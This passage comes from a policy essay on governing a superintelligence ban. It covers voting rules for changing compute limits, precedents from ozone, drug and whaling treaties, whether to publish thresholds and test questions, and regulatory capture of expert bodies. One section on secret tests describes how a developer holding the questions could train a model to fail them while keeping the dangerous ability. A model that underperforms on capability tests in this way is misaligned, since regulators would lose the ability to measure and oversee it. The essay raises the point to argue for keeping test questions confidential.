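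A high threshold for relaxing limits protects better against a biased minority than a simple majority does. Suppose three of the nine experts always vote to relax because of ties to the industry, while the other six judge independently. A wrong relaxation would pass 58% of the time under simple majority, but only 7% of the time if it needed seven votes. The same rules would favour a minority biased towards tightening. Three experts who always voted to tighten would need only one mistaken colleague to impose a needless cut, which would happen 88% of the time. They could also block every relaxation for as long as they stayed on the body.

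These percentages illustrate how the rules work and do not predict how a real body would vote. Nobody knows how often AI experts would be right about a threshold, and experts might vote differently once they knew the rule. For example, an expert who expected a relaxation to fail anyway might vote for it to please an employer.

### The ozone treaty: the same vote in both directions

The Montreal Protocol lets its parties adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers. *Article 2*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, requires them to try to reach consensus first. As a last resort, two-thirds of those voting can decide, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The change binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after notification. Adding a new chemical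 requires a separate, slower amendment procedure.

Parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. Changes adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), so the full process, including the notice period, took at least 14 months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would fall about eightfold in that time. At the older threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall about 3.6-fold.

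The parties partly avoid this problem by agreeing on cuts far in advance. In 2007 they revised the timetable for HCFCs, a group of refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. UNEP's *Annex III* (2007) required developed countries to cut consumption to 25% of a baseline by 2010, 10% by 2015 and zero by 2020, with a small allowance for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. Each cut took effect without another vote, so a government that wanted to stop one had to persuade the others to change the timetable.

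The parties have also used the procedure to relax limits. The 2007 meeting had scheduled reviews of the exemptions, and in 2018 the treaty's technical panel reported a continuing need for HCFCs in fire protection equipment and some other niche uses, according to UNEP. The parties then extended the servicing allowance to fire equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and certain medical aerosols, and left the rest of the phase-out in place.

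UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings, so governments do use this procedure. The same voting rule applies to tightening and relaxing limits, but a country acting alone can depart from the treaty's limits only by adopting stricter ones.

A superintelligence treaty could adapt the double majority by requiring support from most countries with large AI industries and from most of the others. That would protect each group from being outvoted by the other without giving any single government a veto. The United States and China would probably object, because either could then be bound by a limit it had opposed.

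### Cannabis: a relaxation by two votes

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, decides how strictly the 1961 drug treaty controls each substance, with advice from the World Health Organization (WHO). For 59 years, cannabis was in Schedule IV, the treaty's strictest category, alongside heroin, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*.

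According to *CND monitor* (2022), the WHO began a review on 2 December 2016. In November 2018, its expert committee recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV, but the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed the vote the following March. Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs approves WHO recommendation removing cannabis* attributes the delay partly to objections from member states, including the United States. The commission approved the removal on 2 December 2020, four years after the review began, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. The roll call in the commission's *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020) shows that the United States voted in favour.

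The practical change was modest. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, which carries all the treaty's ordinary controls, and the commission did not adopt the WHO's other recommendations on cannabis (UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020)).

A two-thirds rule would have required 35 of the 52 votes cast, so the proposal would have failed badly. For cannabis, a simple majority is easier to defend because the commission can restore the strict listing if the change does harm. With superintelligence, there might be no chance to restore the limit, so a margin of two votes would be a weak basis for relaxing it. But the vote also shows that relaxation can be slow even under a simple majority rule, because governments that fear a political backlash can postpone a vote for years.

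### Whaling: a temporary halt that lasted

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits in a binding schedule, and changing the schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling (U.S. Congress, 1982). The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast.

The International Whaling Commission's schedule sets catch limits of zero from the 1985–86 season onwards, with no expiry date, and requires the commission to keep the rule under review using the best scientific advice. In 1994 the commission endorsed a scientific method for calculating safe catches, which offered a way to relax the limit. It would not use the method until members had also agreed on inspections, and governments never agreed to use it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) reports that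 members recognised in 2007 that those negotiations had reached an impasse.

In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the whaling ban "no longer necessary", according to Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. The resolution was not binding, and the same meeting rejected Japan's proposal for a small coastal hunt, so the ban might still have survived under a simple-majority rule.

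Japan tried again in 2018 with a package that would have set catch limits for some species and let a simple majority change the schedule. It lost by 27 votes to 41, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Day Five*. This time the three-quarters rule made no difference, because most of the members voting opposed the package.

Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. It ended its Antarctic hunt but still hunts whales in its own waters (Mongabay, *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40*, 2026). Norway exempted itself from the ban on commercial whaling by objecting to it in 1982. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Only these three countries have hunted whales commercially since the late 1980s, so the ban has still greatly reduced whaling, but a superintelligence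 ban with three such exceptions might achieve nothing.

The whaling rule also shows the problem with requiring a high threshold for every change. Imposing the ban took three-quarters of the votes, as lifting it would, so the rule protects whatever limit is already in place. Unlike a catch limit of zero, a fixed compute limit becomes looser as training methods improve. Under the same rule, a minority that wanted weaker controls would only have to block each cut to the compute limit and wait.

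### One-way rules in the drafts

Scher and colleagues argue that their draft treaty resists short-term pressure to relax its thresholds because the Executive Council must agree by consensus to amend it. But either the United States or China could also veto a permanent cut to the thresholds, and the Director-General's emergency cuts lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. A limit is therefore easy to tighten for a month but hard to change permanently in either direction. Since a fixed limit weakens by itself, a deadlock would favour the side that wants looser limits.

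The draft favours restriction more strongly for medium-sized training runs. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run, so either side can stop it. Exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles are easier to obtain. The technical body may authorise them, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP, if the Director-General considers them safe and neither government vetoes them. These exceptions could preserve some benefits of AI during a ban, but they also allow the limit to be relaxed without a positive vote by the Council.

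Clause 12 of ControlAI's British draft makes it easier to put a company on a register than to take it off. The Home Secretary can designate a company that supplies computing power as a "regulated resource provider" by giving it notice with reasons. The company must then keep records of its customers and report on its capacity. Removing it from the register takes a vote in Parliament, even if the company has stopped supplying computing power. This makes it harder for a large company to lobby its way off the register, but Parliament would also have to spend time on uncontroversial removals.

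The draft makes the more important rules easier to relax. Parliament must approve any additional precursor skill, and under general British law the minister would normally need the same approval to remove it. But the minister could use the negative procedure to weaken the precautions developers must take, without a vote. It would make more sense to require a vote for weakening the precautions and let the minister remove inactive companies from the register without one.

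Emergency directions, the minister's orders to stop a named activity, also favour restriction. They last up to six months, but the minister can renew them repeatedly after reviewing them and giving Parliament reasons each time. Parliament does not have to approve renewals, so in theory the minister could keep a temporary order in force for years.

### Keeping strict limits from becoming permanent

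Critics of asymmetric rules can cite whaling as a case of lock-in, where a ban outlasts the uncertainty that justified it. The best protection is to state in the annex what evidence would justify relaxing a limit. For example, the body could raise a limit once two independent laboratories have shown that they can reliably detect a specified dangerous ability in models of that size. The body would still have to vote, but members who opposed the change would need to explain which requirement was unmet. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest are too general for this, since people could argue indefinitely about whether an "established consensus" exists.

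A limit can weaken if nobody tightens it as training methods improve. To prevent this, the annex could schedule a series of cuts, as the Montreal Protocol does, and require seven of the body's nine votes to cancel one. The limit would then roughly keep pace with better training methods even if the body did nothing. If progress slowed, the body would repeatedly need seven votes to prevent needless cuts, so the legislature should also review the schedule at fixed intervals.

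If the whole ban expired after five years unless governments renewed it, a deadlock would relax every limit at once. An expiry date would better suit an extra cut to a limit that four experts had made in a hurry. The cut could lapse after six months unless five experts confirmed it. If the experts made fresh, independent errors in the second vote, a wrong cut would pass both votes only 2.7% of the time, compared with 9.9% in a single simple-majority vote. A justified cut would pass both 88% of the time, and the public would have the protection of the four-vote rule while the experts did more tests. American emergency drug listings similarly lapse unless officials complete the ordinary procedure.

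None of this stops a country from leaving. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, others could use force even against a country that had left and given up its large chip clusters, if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest, among other things, that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. A government would take an enormous risk by accepting such a switch, especially if it feared that a rival might use it during an unrelated crisis. Reviews that offer a realistic chance of relaxing the limits would give countries a less drastic reason to stay.

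A high threshold also raises a democratic objection, because it lets one generation's majority restrict the next. In Britain this problem would be limited, because the seven-vote rule would bind only the expert body, and a later Parliament could repeal the Act, including its voting rules, by simple majority. Under a treaty, a later government could only persuade the other members or leave. Negotiators could make the seven-vote rule expire after ten years unless a simple majority of the members renewed it, while the limits stayed in force. A later majority could then make relaxation easier, but it would still have to vote openly for each higher limit.

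## Publishing the thresholds or keeping them secret

Developers need to know a limit to obey it, but publishing it also shows them how far they can go. Soon after the United States published new export limits in 2022, Nvidia adapted two AI chips to stay within them. Courts have mostly refused to let governments enforce rules that people could not read, although they have accepted more secrecy about how officials check compliance.

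### Chips built to fit the limit

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that reached two thresholds at once. The thresholds were 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips and 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia's A100 reached both. By early November the company was making the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Euronews (2022) reported Nvidia's statement that the new chip met the government's "clear test" and that buyers could not program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia also adapted its newer H100 for China and sold it as the H800, Fortune (2023) reported.

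Slower links between chips make it harder to train one model on many of them, but developers can work around this. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which have slower links, to train its V3 model, which exceeds the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

American officials closed the gap with a new rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, 406 days after the Bureau of Industry and Security released the old one. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips below the first limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new rule dropped the data-exchange threshold, since the A800 and H800 had been legal only because they fell below it. It kept the computing threshold but now multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The old figure of 600 at 8 bits became 4,800, and an H100 scores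 15,840. A second threshold covers computing power relative to the chip's area, so that companies cannot escape the limit by splitting the same power across smaller chips.

The bureau also made it less attractive to design a chip just below the line by requiring companies to notify the government before sending certain such chips to China. Officials then have 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*). But Nvidia soon designed more chips for the Chinese market, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around "a particular cut line", she would control it "the very next day". The government did not restrict the H20, one of the new chips, until April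 2025.

Keeping the limits secret would probably have helped only briefly. Nvidia would have had to ask whether each chip needed a licence, and the answers would have revealed where the limits were. An AI developer could find a secret compute limit in the same way. If it knew only that the limit was between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, five yes-or-no rulings on planned training runs could narrow the range until its upper end was only 1.24 times its lower end. The regulator could refuse to answer, but then honest developers could not plan their work.

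Publication also helped the bureau correct its rule. Companies pointed out that the 2022 wording allowed several ways to calculate a chip's speed, and the bureau rewrote the instructions. If the formula had been secret, officials might not have learned of the problem until a company disputed a decision.

### Why testers hide the questions

The case for secrecy is stronger for test questions. A model trained on the questions and answers can repeat the answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Companies usually want high scores, so leaked questions tend to make models look more capable than they are. A ban would reverse that incentive, because a high score could stop a project. A developer with the questions could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying ability. If it knew only the test's subject, it would have to suppress the ability more broadly,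 which would be harder to do without weakening the model.

Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs correct answers to difficult practical problems, and those answers could help a person make one.

Secrecy makes doubts about capability tests harder to resolve, because outside scientists cannot check the questions for faults. Schools deal with a similar problem by publishing the syllabus before an exam and the questions afterwards. AI testers could publish their methods at the start and release harmless questions after replacing them.

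### The passenger with the tennis racquets

On 25 September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded anyway, and staff ordered him off the aircraft.

In 2002 the EU published a list of banned articles as an annex to its regulation on aviation security. The list used general descriptions, such as "baseball clubs or similar instruments". In 2003 the European Commission adopted a second regulation with more detailed measures in an annex, and it amended that annex in 2004. It never published the annex, although the preamble to the amendment stressed that passengers needed clear information about what they could not carry.

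Heinrich asked an Austrian tribunal to declare his treatment illegal, and the tribunal asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an unpublished annex could bind anyone. Eleanor Sharpston, the advocate general who advised the court, warned that if it could, legislators could avoid publishing a law by putting its substance in an annex (*Advocaat-Generaal Sharpston*). The court ruled on 10 March 2009 that the annex had no binding force to the extent that it was meant to impose obligations on individuals. According to the European Court of Justice's *A List of Articles Prohibited on Board Aeroplanes Cannot Be Enforced* (2009), the judges would not say for certain that the annex changed the list of banned articles, because it was unpublished, but they inferred from the amendment's preamble that it had.

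In *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), the European Court of Justice relied partly on legal certainty, which also underlies the rule that people must be able to foresee what counts as a crime. The court held that the duty to publish applied whether the measures bound passengers directly or required member states to bind them. The EU would therefore probably have to publish a compute limit even if an international body addressed it only to governments.

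The regulation of 2002 let authorities withhold sensitive procedures, detailed criteria for exemptions, and the performance criteria and acceptance tests for security equipment. The list of banned articles was in none of those categories, so passengers had a right to know which articles were banned but not how well scanners would detect them. The European Union's *Regulation 300/2008* (2008) made a similar distinction a year before the judgment. Under its preamble, the Commission should, as a general rule, publish measures that directly affect passengers, and should give sensitive details only to operators with a legitimate interest. Statewatch's *EU* noted that the Commission had "finally" published its full passenger rules in August 2008.

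### Notice to one person

In the early 1930s, American prosecutors charged people with breaking an oil regulation that officials had accidentally deleted, and the government discovered the mistake only when a case was on its way to the Supreme Court. Partly in response, Congress created the Federal Register in 1935 as a central place to publish such rules. Under current law, an agency that fails to publish a general rule there as required cannot use it against anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of its terms. British law gives a similar defence to people charged under regulations that the government had not yet issued, unless officials had taken reasonable steps to make them known.

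Because of the exception for actual notice, a confidential American rule can bind people who have been told about it. In 2002, John Gilmore refused to show identification at two California airports and asked to see the rule that required it. The government kept the text secret, but a federal appeals court read it privately and upheld the policy in 2006, partly because airline staff had told Gilmore what to do and the policy carried no criminal penalty. Heinrich had also heard about the ban from airport staff, but that did not make the unpublished annex binding in Europe.

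A regulator can act quickly by notifying companies individually. In August 2022, before the public rule on chip exports, American officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips in China. An AI regulator could send such a letter to a company planning a dangerous training run and publish a general limit later. The letter would bind only that company, so a competitor the regulator didn't know about could still lawfully start the same kind of run.

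### Knowledge that is secret from the start

Some prohibitions are hard to publish because a precise description would reveal the dangerous information. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, data on nuclear weapons are "born secret", even when a private person works them out without seeing a government document. The Act is public, but the guides officials use to determine which facts remain secret are partly classified.

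In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, whereas wrongly blocking it would restrict press freedom. The editors and Morland declined security clearances, so they could not read some of the evidence in the case. That September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. Scher and colleagues note that the constitutional question remains unresolved.

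An AI annex could have the same problem if it listed newly discovered training methods that use much less compute. Others might learn which method to try from a description clear enough for researchers to follow. MIRI's whitelist partly avoids this because it names approved methods. Article IX of the draft would also require each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. Researchers who report a discovery would need protection from punishment for making it, or they might keep it secret.

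### A public duty with confidential details

American nuclear power plants work under a security rule that is partly public and partly secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, defines the attack that their security must be able to defeat, called the "design basis threat". The public regulation describes attackers who may be well trained, willing to die, armed with automatic weapons and helped by an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Details such as the number of attackers and the size of the bomb are in confidential documents. These are shared with plant operators, and with officials and contractors who pass a background check and need the information for their work.

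The NRC first adopted such a rule in the 1970s. In 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, it sent operators confidential orders that increased the severity of the threat they had to plan for. Congress then told the NRC to revise the public regulation and consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks and threats from the air. The NRC issued the new text in 2007 after taking public comments.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which had access to the confidential material, described how the NRC prepared the 2003 version. The NRC's specialists studied intelligence about terrorists' weapons and methods, drafted a threat and sent the draft to the nuclear industry and others. They then removed some weapons that the industry had objected to, and the commissioners made the final decision. The audit office warned that this made it look as if the NRC had based the threat on what companies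 thought they could afford to resist. Outsiders could not judge whether the criticism was fair, because they could not compare the drafts. Campaigners also objected that the NRC did not require plants to defend themselves against an attack by aircraft, but a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2009.

This arrangement would be easiest to copy for AI with a small group of licensed developers. The law could publicly require a licence for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the regulator could then give licence holders confidential security requirements. A ban that also binds students and hobbyists could not work this way, because the regulator would not know whom to tell.

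### Secrecy in the treaty and the British bill

MIRI's draft treaty states its compute limits openly, but MIRI describes the details of model tests as "secret by default". Under Article XIII, the technical body may tell governments which tests it ran and give them a summary. The Director-General may release details if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The article gives no other ground for release, so the Director-General might be unable to publish test details just to answer a claim that a new limit was biased.

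The secrecy would also be unequal. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. This probably includes the full test results, while other countries might see only a summary. Both governments have leading AI developers on their territory and might be tempted to pass the test questions on to them.

Article III does not require the Director-General to publish an emergency change to a limit. National governments could hardly punish anyone for breaking a limit they had not yet announced, so the draft should require the body to publish each new limit when it takes effect.

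ControlAI's British draft goes further in protecting test methods. Under clause 25, inspectors can test a company's AI system without anyone from the company watching, unless the inspectors need technical help. They can also forbid the company from keeping or copying the test's design, content or detailed results. The minister may release only general conclusions from which nobody could infer the test methods.

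This fits awkwardly with clause 13, which lets regulations prescribe test methods and thresholds as evidence that a dangerous skill has improved. Because regulations are public, developers could read about any prescribed method. If inspectors used a secret method instead, its results would lack the special status that the regulations give.

Clause 37 lets the government use information from inspections in a prosecution. But clause 25 makes no exception for criminal trials, so read literally, it would stop the minister from showing the defence the test questions or detailed scores. British prosecutors must normally disclose evidence that could help the defendant, and they may have to abandon a case if they cannot. The bill could avoid this problem by letting an independent expert examine the test for the defence under a duty of confidentiality.

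Clause 35 allows a "restricted annex" to the government's annual report on international risks, but the annex cannot set thresholds. The report must identify research that may count as a banned objective, and the minister could put that assessment in the annex if publishing it would harm national security. A laboratory might then continue its work without knowing that the government already considered it illegal. The minister may share the annex with foreign governments, but the clause does not say that anyone in Parliament can see it. By contrast, clause 34 gives the full emergency plans to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

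### What could stay secret

The cases suggest that people should be able to read any requirement in an AI annex before they can be punished for breaking it, and that officials can keep more of the rest secret.

| Element | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, such as 10^25 FLOP | Everyone | Crossing it can be a crime |
| Counting rules and general test method | Everyone | Developers need to check their own work, and outsiders can find mistakes |
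| Test questions | Testers, and an independent expert for the defence | Developers could train a model to fail them |
| Results | A summary for the developer; for the public, overall findings and the reasons for any new limit | Details might reveal the questions or a dangerous method |
| Signs that trigger an inspection | Inspectors | An inspection is not a punishment |

American tax rules are public, but the Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formulas it uses to choose returns for audit. An AI regulator could similarly publish a limit of 10^25 FLOP and privately decide to inspect some training runs above 5 × 10^24.

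A law that bans any model scoring above 60% on a secret hacking test can be unfair to developers, even though it seems to pass the sorting because the limit and the general method are public. Developers cannot work out their score in advance, and they might commit the crime before anyone tests the model. A fairer law would treat a high score as grounds for ordering the developer to stop, and punish only those who disobeyed. The emergency directions in clause 29 of the British draft work much like this.

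A training method that is too dangerous to name is a harder case. The regulator could describe it in confidence to licensed laboratories and punish only people who had received the description. Someone who discovered the method independently could then use it lawfully until officials found out and sent an order. Publishing the method would close that gap but could teach it to others. A whitelist like MIRI's would avoid that choice but would delay harmless research.

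## Studies of capture, independence and public trust in expert bodies

Publishing a limit doesn't show whether the people who chose it were impartial. Studies of American drug committees have found that some members with ties to a company favour its products, though seldom in large enough numbers to change the result. Governments have also removed experts who disagreed with them. Both problems could be worse for AI, because companies employ so many of the people who understand it.

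### Why legislatures delegate

Legislators rarely have the knowledge to write technical rules. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran examined major American laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave agencies more freedom in technically complex fields, and less when the president belonged to the other party.

Delegation can also make a government's promise more believable. Governments gave central banks control of interest rates partly because voters and investors expected politicians to cut rates before elections. A government that bans superintelligence might similarly want to relax the ban once a domestic company comes close to building it.

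Politicians also delegate to avoid blame. From 1988, Congress let independent commissions choose which military bases to close and kept only the power to reject a whole list, so no member had to vote to close a particular base. A minister could likewise blame an expert body if a lower compute limit led to job losses.

A government that delegates to gain expertise needs a different kind of body from one that delegates to make its promise credible. Advisers can supply knowledge, but only decision-makers who can't easily be dismissed can hold a government to its promise. The draft bans of 2025 and 2026 don't put independent experts in that position, so delegation under them would add expertise but little commitment.

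### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A favourable rule can be worth a lot to a few companies, while its cost is spread so thinly across the public that hardly anyone fights it. Some of Stigler's evidence came from numerical thresholds: the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. These limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways.

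In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for claims of capture, because nobody can disprove the charge if any rule that an industry likes counts. An accuser should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and plausibly helped to cause it. They also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. A compute limit that lobbyists had doubled might be only weak capture, since it could still stop the most dangerous training runs.

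In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they respect its people and move in the same social circles. This seems a serious risk for AI, where regulators and developers often trained in the same laboratories. It is also hard to prove, because it can happen without anyone asking for a favour.

### Financial ties and votes

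Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) is among the largest studies of how experts with financial ties vote. Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes cast between 1997 and 2011 by 1,379 members of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. For members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval, the odds of voting in its favour were 1.49 times those of members with no ties. The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's. If a member with no ties had an even chance of supporting the company, these ratios would correspond to chances of about 60% and 83%.

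Members with ties to both the drug company and its competitors showed no clear bias. This gives little reason to expect the same from experts who define superintelligence for a ban. Drug companies compete over a particular approval, but AI developers could all gain from a looser limit, so the biases from ties to several of them might not cancel out.

The study found an association, which could arise because money influences members or because companies hire experts who already think well of their products. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes. Excluding the members with conflicts would not have reversed the majority at any meeting they examined. Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) combined studies covering 629 advisory committee reports. Reports by authors with conflicts were 1.2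 times as likely to be favourable, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.45 just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

Biased advice also matters less if officials ignore it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) studied meetings from 2010 to 2021. The agency usually followed the votes, but when the agency and a committee disagreed, the agency was more often the one favouring approval. It also consulted committees less often over time, and it usually did not consult a committee again before approving a drug the committee had voted against. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets this as the agency using committees to gain public legitimacy while avoiding their scrutiny of controversial reversals.

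Evidence from Europe is more often about experts' financial ties than their votes. In 2017 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 46% of the experts on the European Food Safety Authority's panels had financial conflicts of interest, down from 59% in 2013. The authority disputed the group's definition of a conflict. Because the panels normally work by consensus, researchers can't easily compare individual votes as Pham-Kanter did. If an expert body on AI published each member's vote, researchers could do such a study, but members might then vote with future employers in mind.

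### When a government dislikes the advice

In October 2009 the British Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, had argued in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. He had also criticised the government for moving cannabis to a stricter class against the council's advice. Johnson said that an adviser couldn't also campaign against government policy. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

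Johnson's argument about roles had some merit, since ministers answer to Parliament for drug policy and advisers don't. But the council only advised, so Nutt's criticism took no power from anyone. The main effect of the dismissal was to warn other experts that they could lose their posts for disagreeing in public.

In March 2010 the government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. They protect advisers' academic freedom and right to speak publicly, and state that ministers should explain why they reject advice. They also state that neither side should act to undermine mutual trust. A minister could still use that clause against an outspoken adviser. A year later Parliament removed the requirement for the drug council to include particular professions, such as doctors and chemists, which gave ministers more freedom to choose its members.

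Officials can use a conflict-of-interest rule to choose friendlier experts. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. Employees of companies the agency regulated could still serve. A federal judge struck the rule down in 2020 because the agency had not properly explained it.

### Finding independent AI experts

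Few people have trained or tested the most advanced AI, and companies employ many of them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) reported in *Science* that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Excluding everyone with past ties to these companies would leave an expert body short of practical knowledge.

The EU therefore restricts current ties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of its scientific panel from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant interests of close family members, and the panel's secretariat must publish the declarations. The rules set no waiting period before or after service. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, formerly worked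 at OpenAI and are now on the Commission's list of members. Their experience is useful, but a member who hoped to join a company after a two-year term might hesitate to anger it.

The rules give members more protection from dismissal than Nutt had, because the listed grounds for dismissal concern independence and confidentiality, not public disagreement with the Commission. But the Commission chooses the members, decides whether to renew their terms and assigns them to tasks. It also pays them only for work that its AI Office has requested. Members may prepare a warning about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but apparently without a fee. A ban's expert body should pay its members for such warnings from a budget that the enforcing agency doesn't control.

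The British and American AI institutes have less formal independence. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was still part of a government department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was part of the US Commerce Department. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names as Britain shifted its emphasis to security and America to standards and innovation. The institutes may still produce honest tests, but either government could change its institute's priorities again. The British institute has also relied largely on developers' voluntary cooperation, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

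### Amodei, Sacks and "regulatory capture"

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading AI companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that it would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and the government could block training or release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, so this was a plan to slow development, not to ban superintelligence.

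David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs but companies making many small custom models could not. He had raised a related objection in October to an Anthropic-drafted bill with a 10^25 FLOP threshold, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

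Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks feared that any approval agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

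Sacks is right that fixed costs can protect large companies, as the pathogen rules show. A fixed compute threshold would also cover more companies as chips got cheaper. But a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover most of Anthropic's own recent models, which a threshold of 10^26 would miss. The charge of capture is unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not passed the plan, so policy has not yet moved in anyone's favour, and because the two men disagree about what the public interest requires.

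Critics who want stricter rules also distrust Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued in September that the industry should not regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) added that bank inspectors have influence only because the government can punish banks, while the outside monitoring in Amodei's first proposal lacked that backing. The November plan partly addresses that criticism by making compliance a legal duty.

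The leaked draft bill gives the critics more concrete evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

Sacks preferred to rely on product liability to discipline developers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wanted both regulation and liability, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One advantage of liability for ordinary harms is that no expert body has to predict them. But liability can't replace a ban on superintelligence, because courts can't compensate people for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

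Exemptions for small companies would reduce the risk of capture in a testing law, but in a ban they would leave the same gap as the federal draft's revenue test. A ban would also give leading companies a different advantage. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP and applied only to new training, a company that already had a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could keep selling it, while newcomers could not lawfully train a rival with that much compute. To remove that advantage, drafters would have to restrict existing models too.

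### What the public wants, and whom it trusts

Polls from 2025 show broad support for limits on superintelligence, but their questions differ. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign for a ban, commissioned polls on whether to allow superintelligence. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked who should test AI. The Pew Research Center asked people whether they trusted particular governments to regulate AI.

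| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
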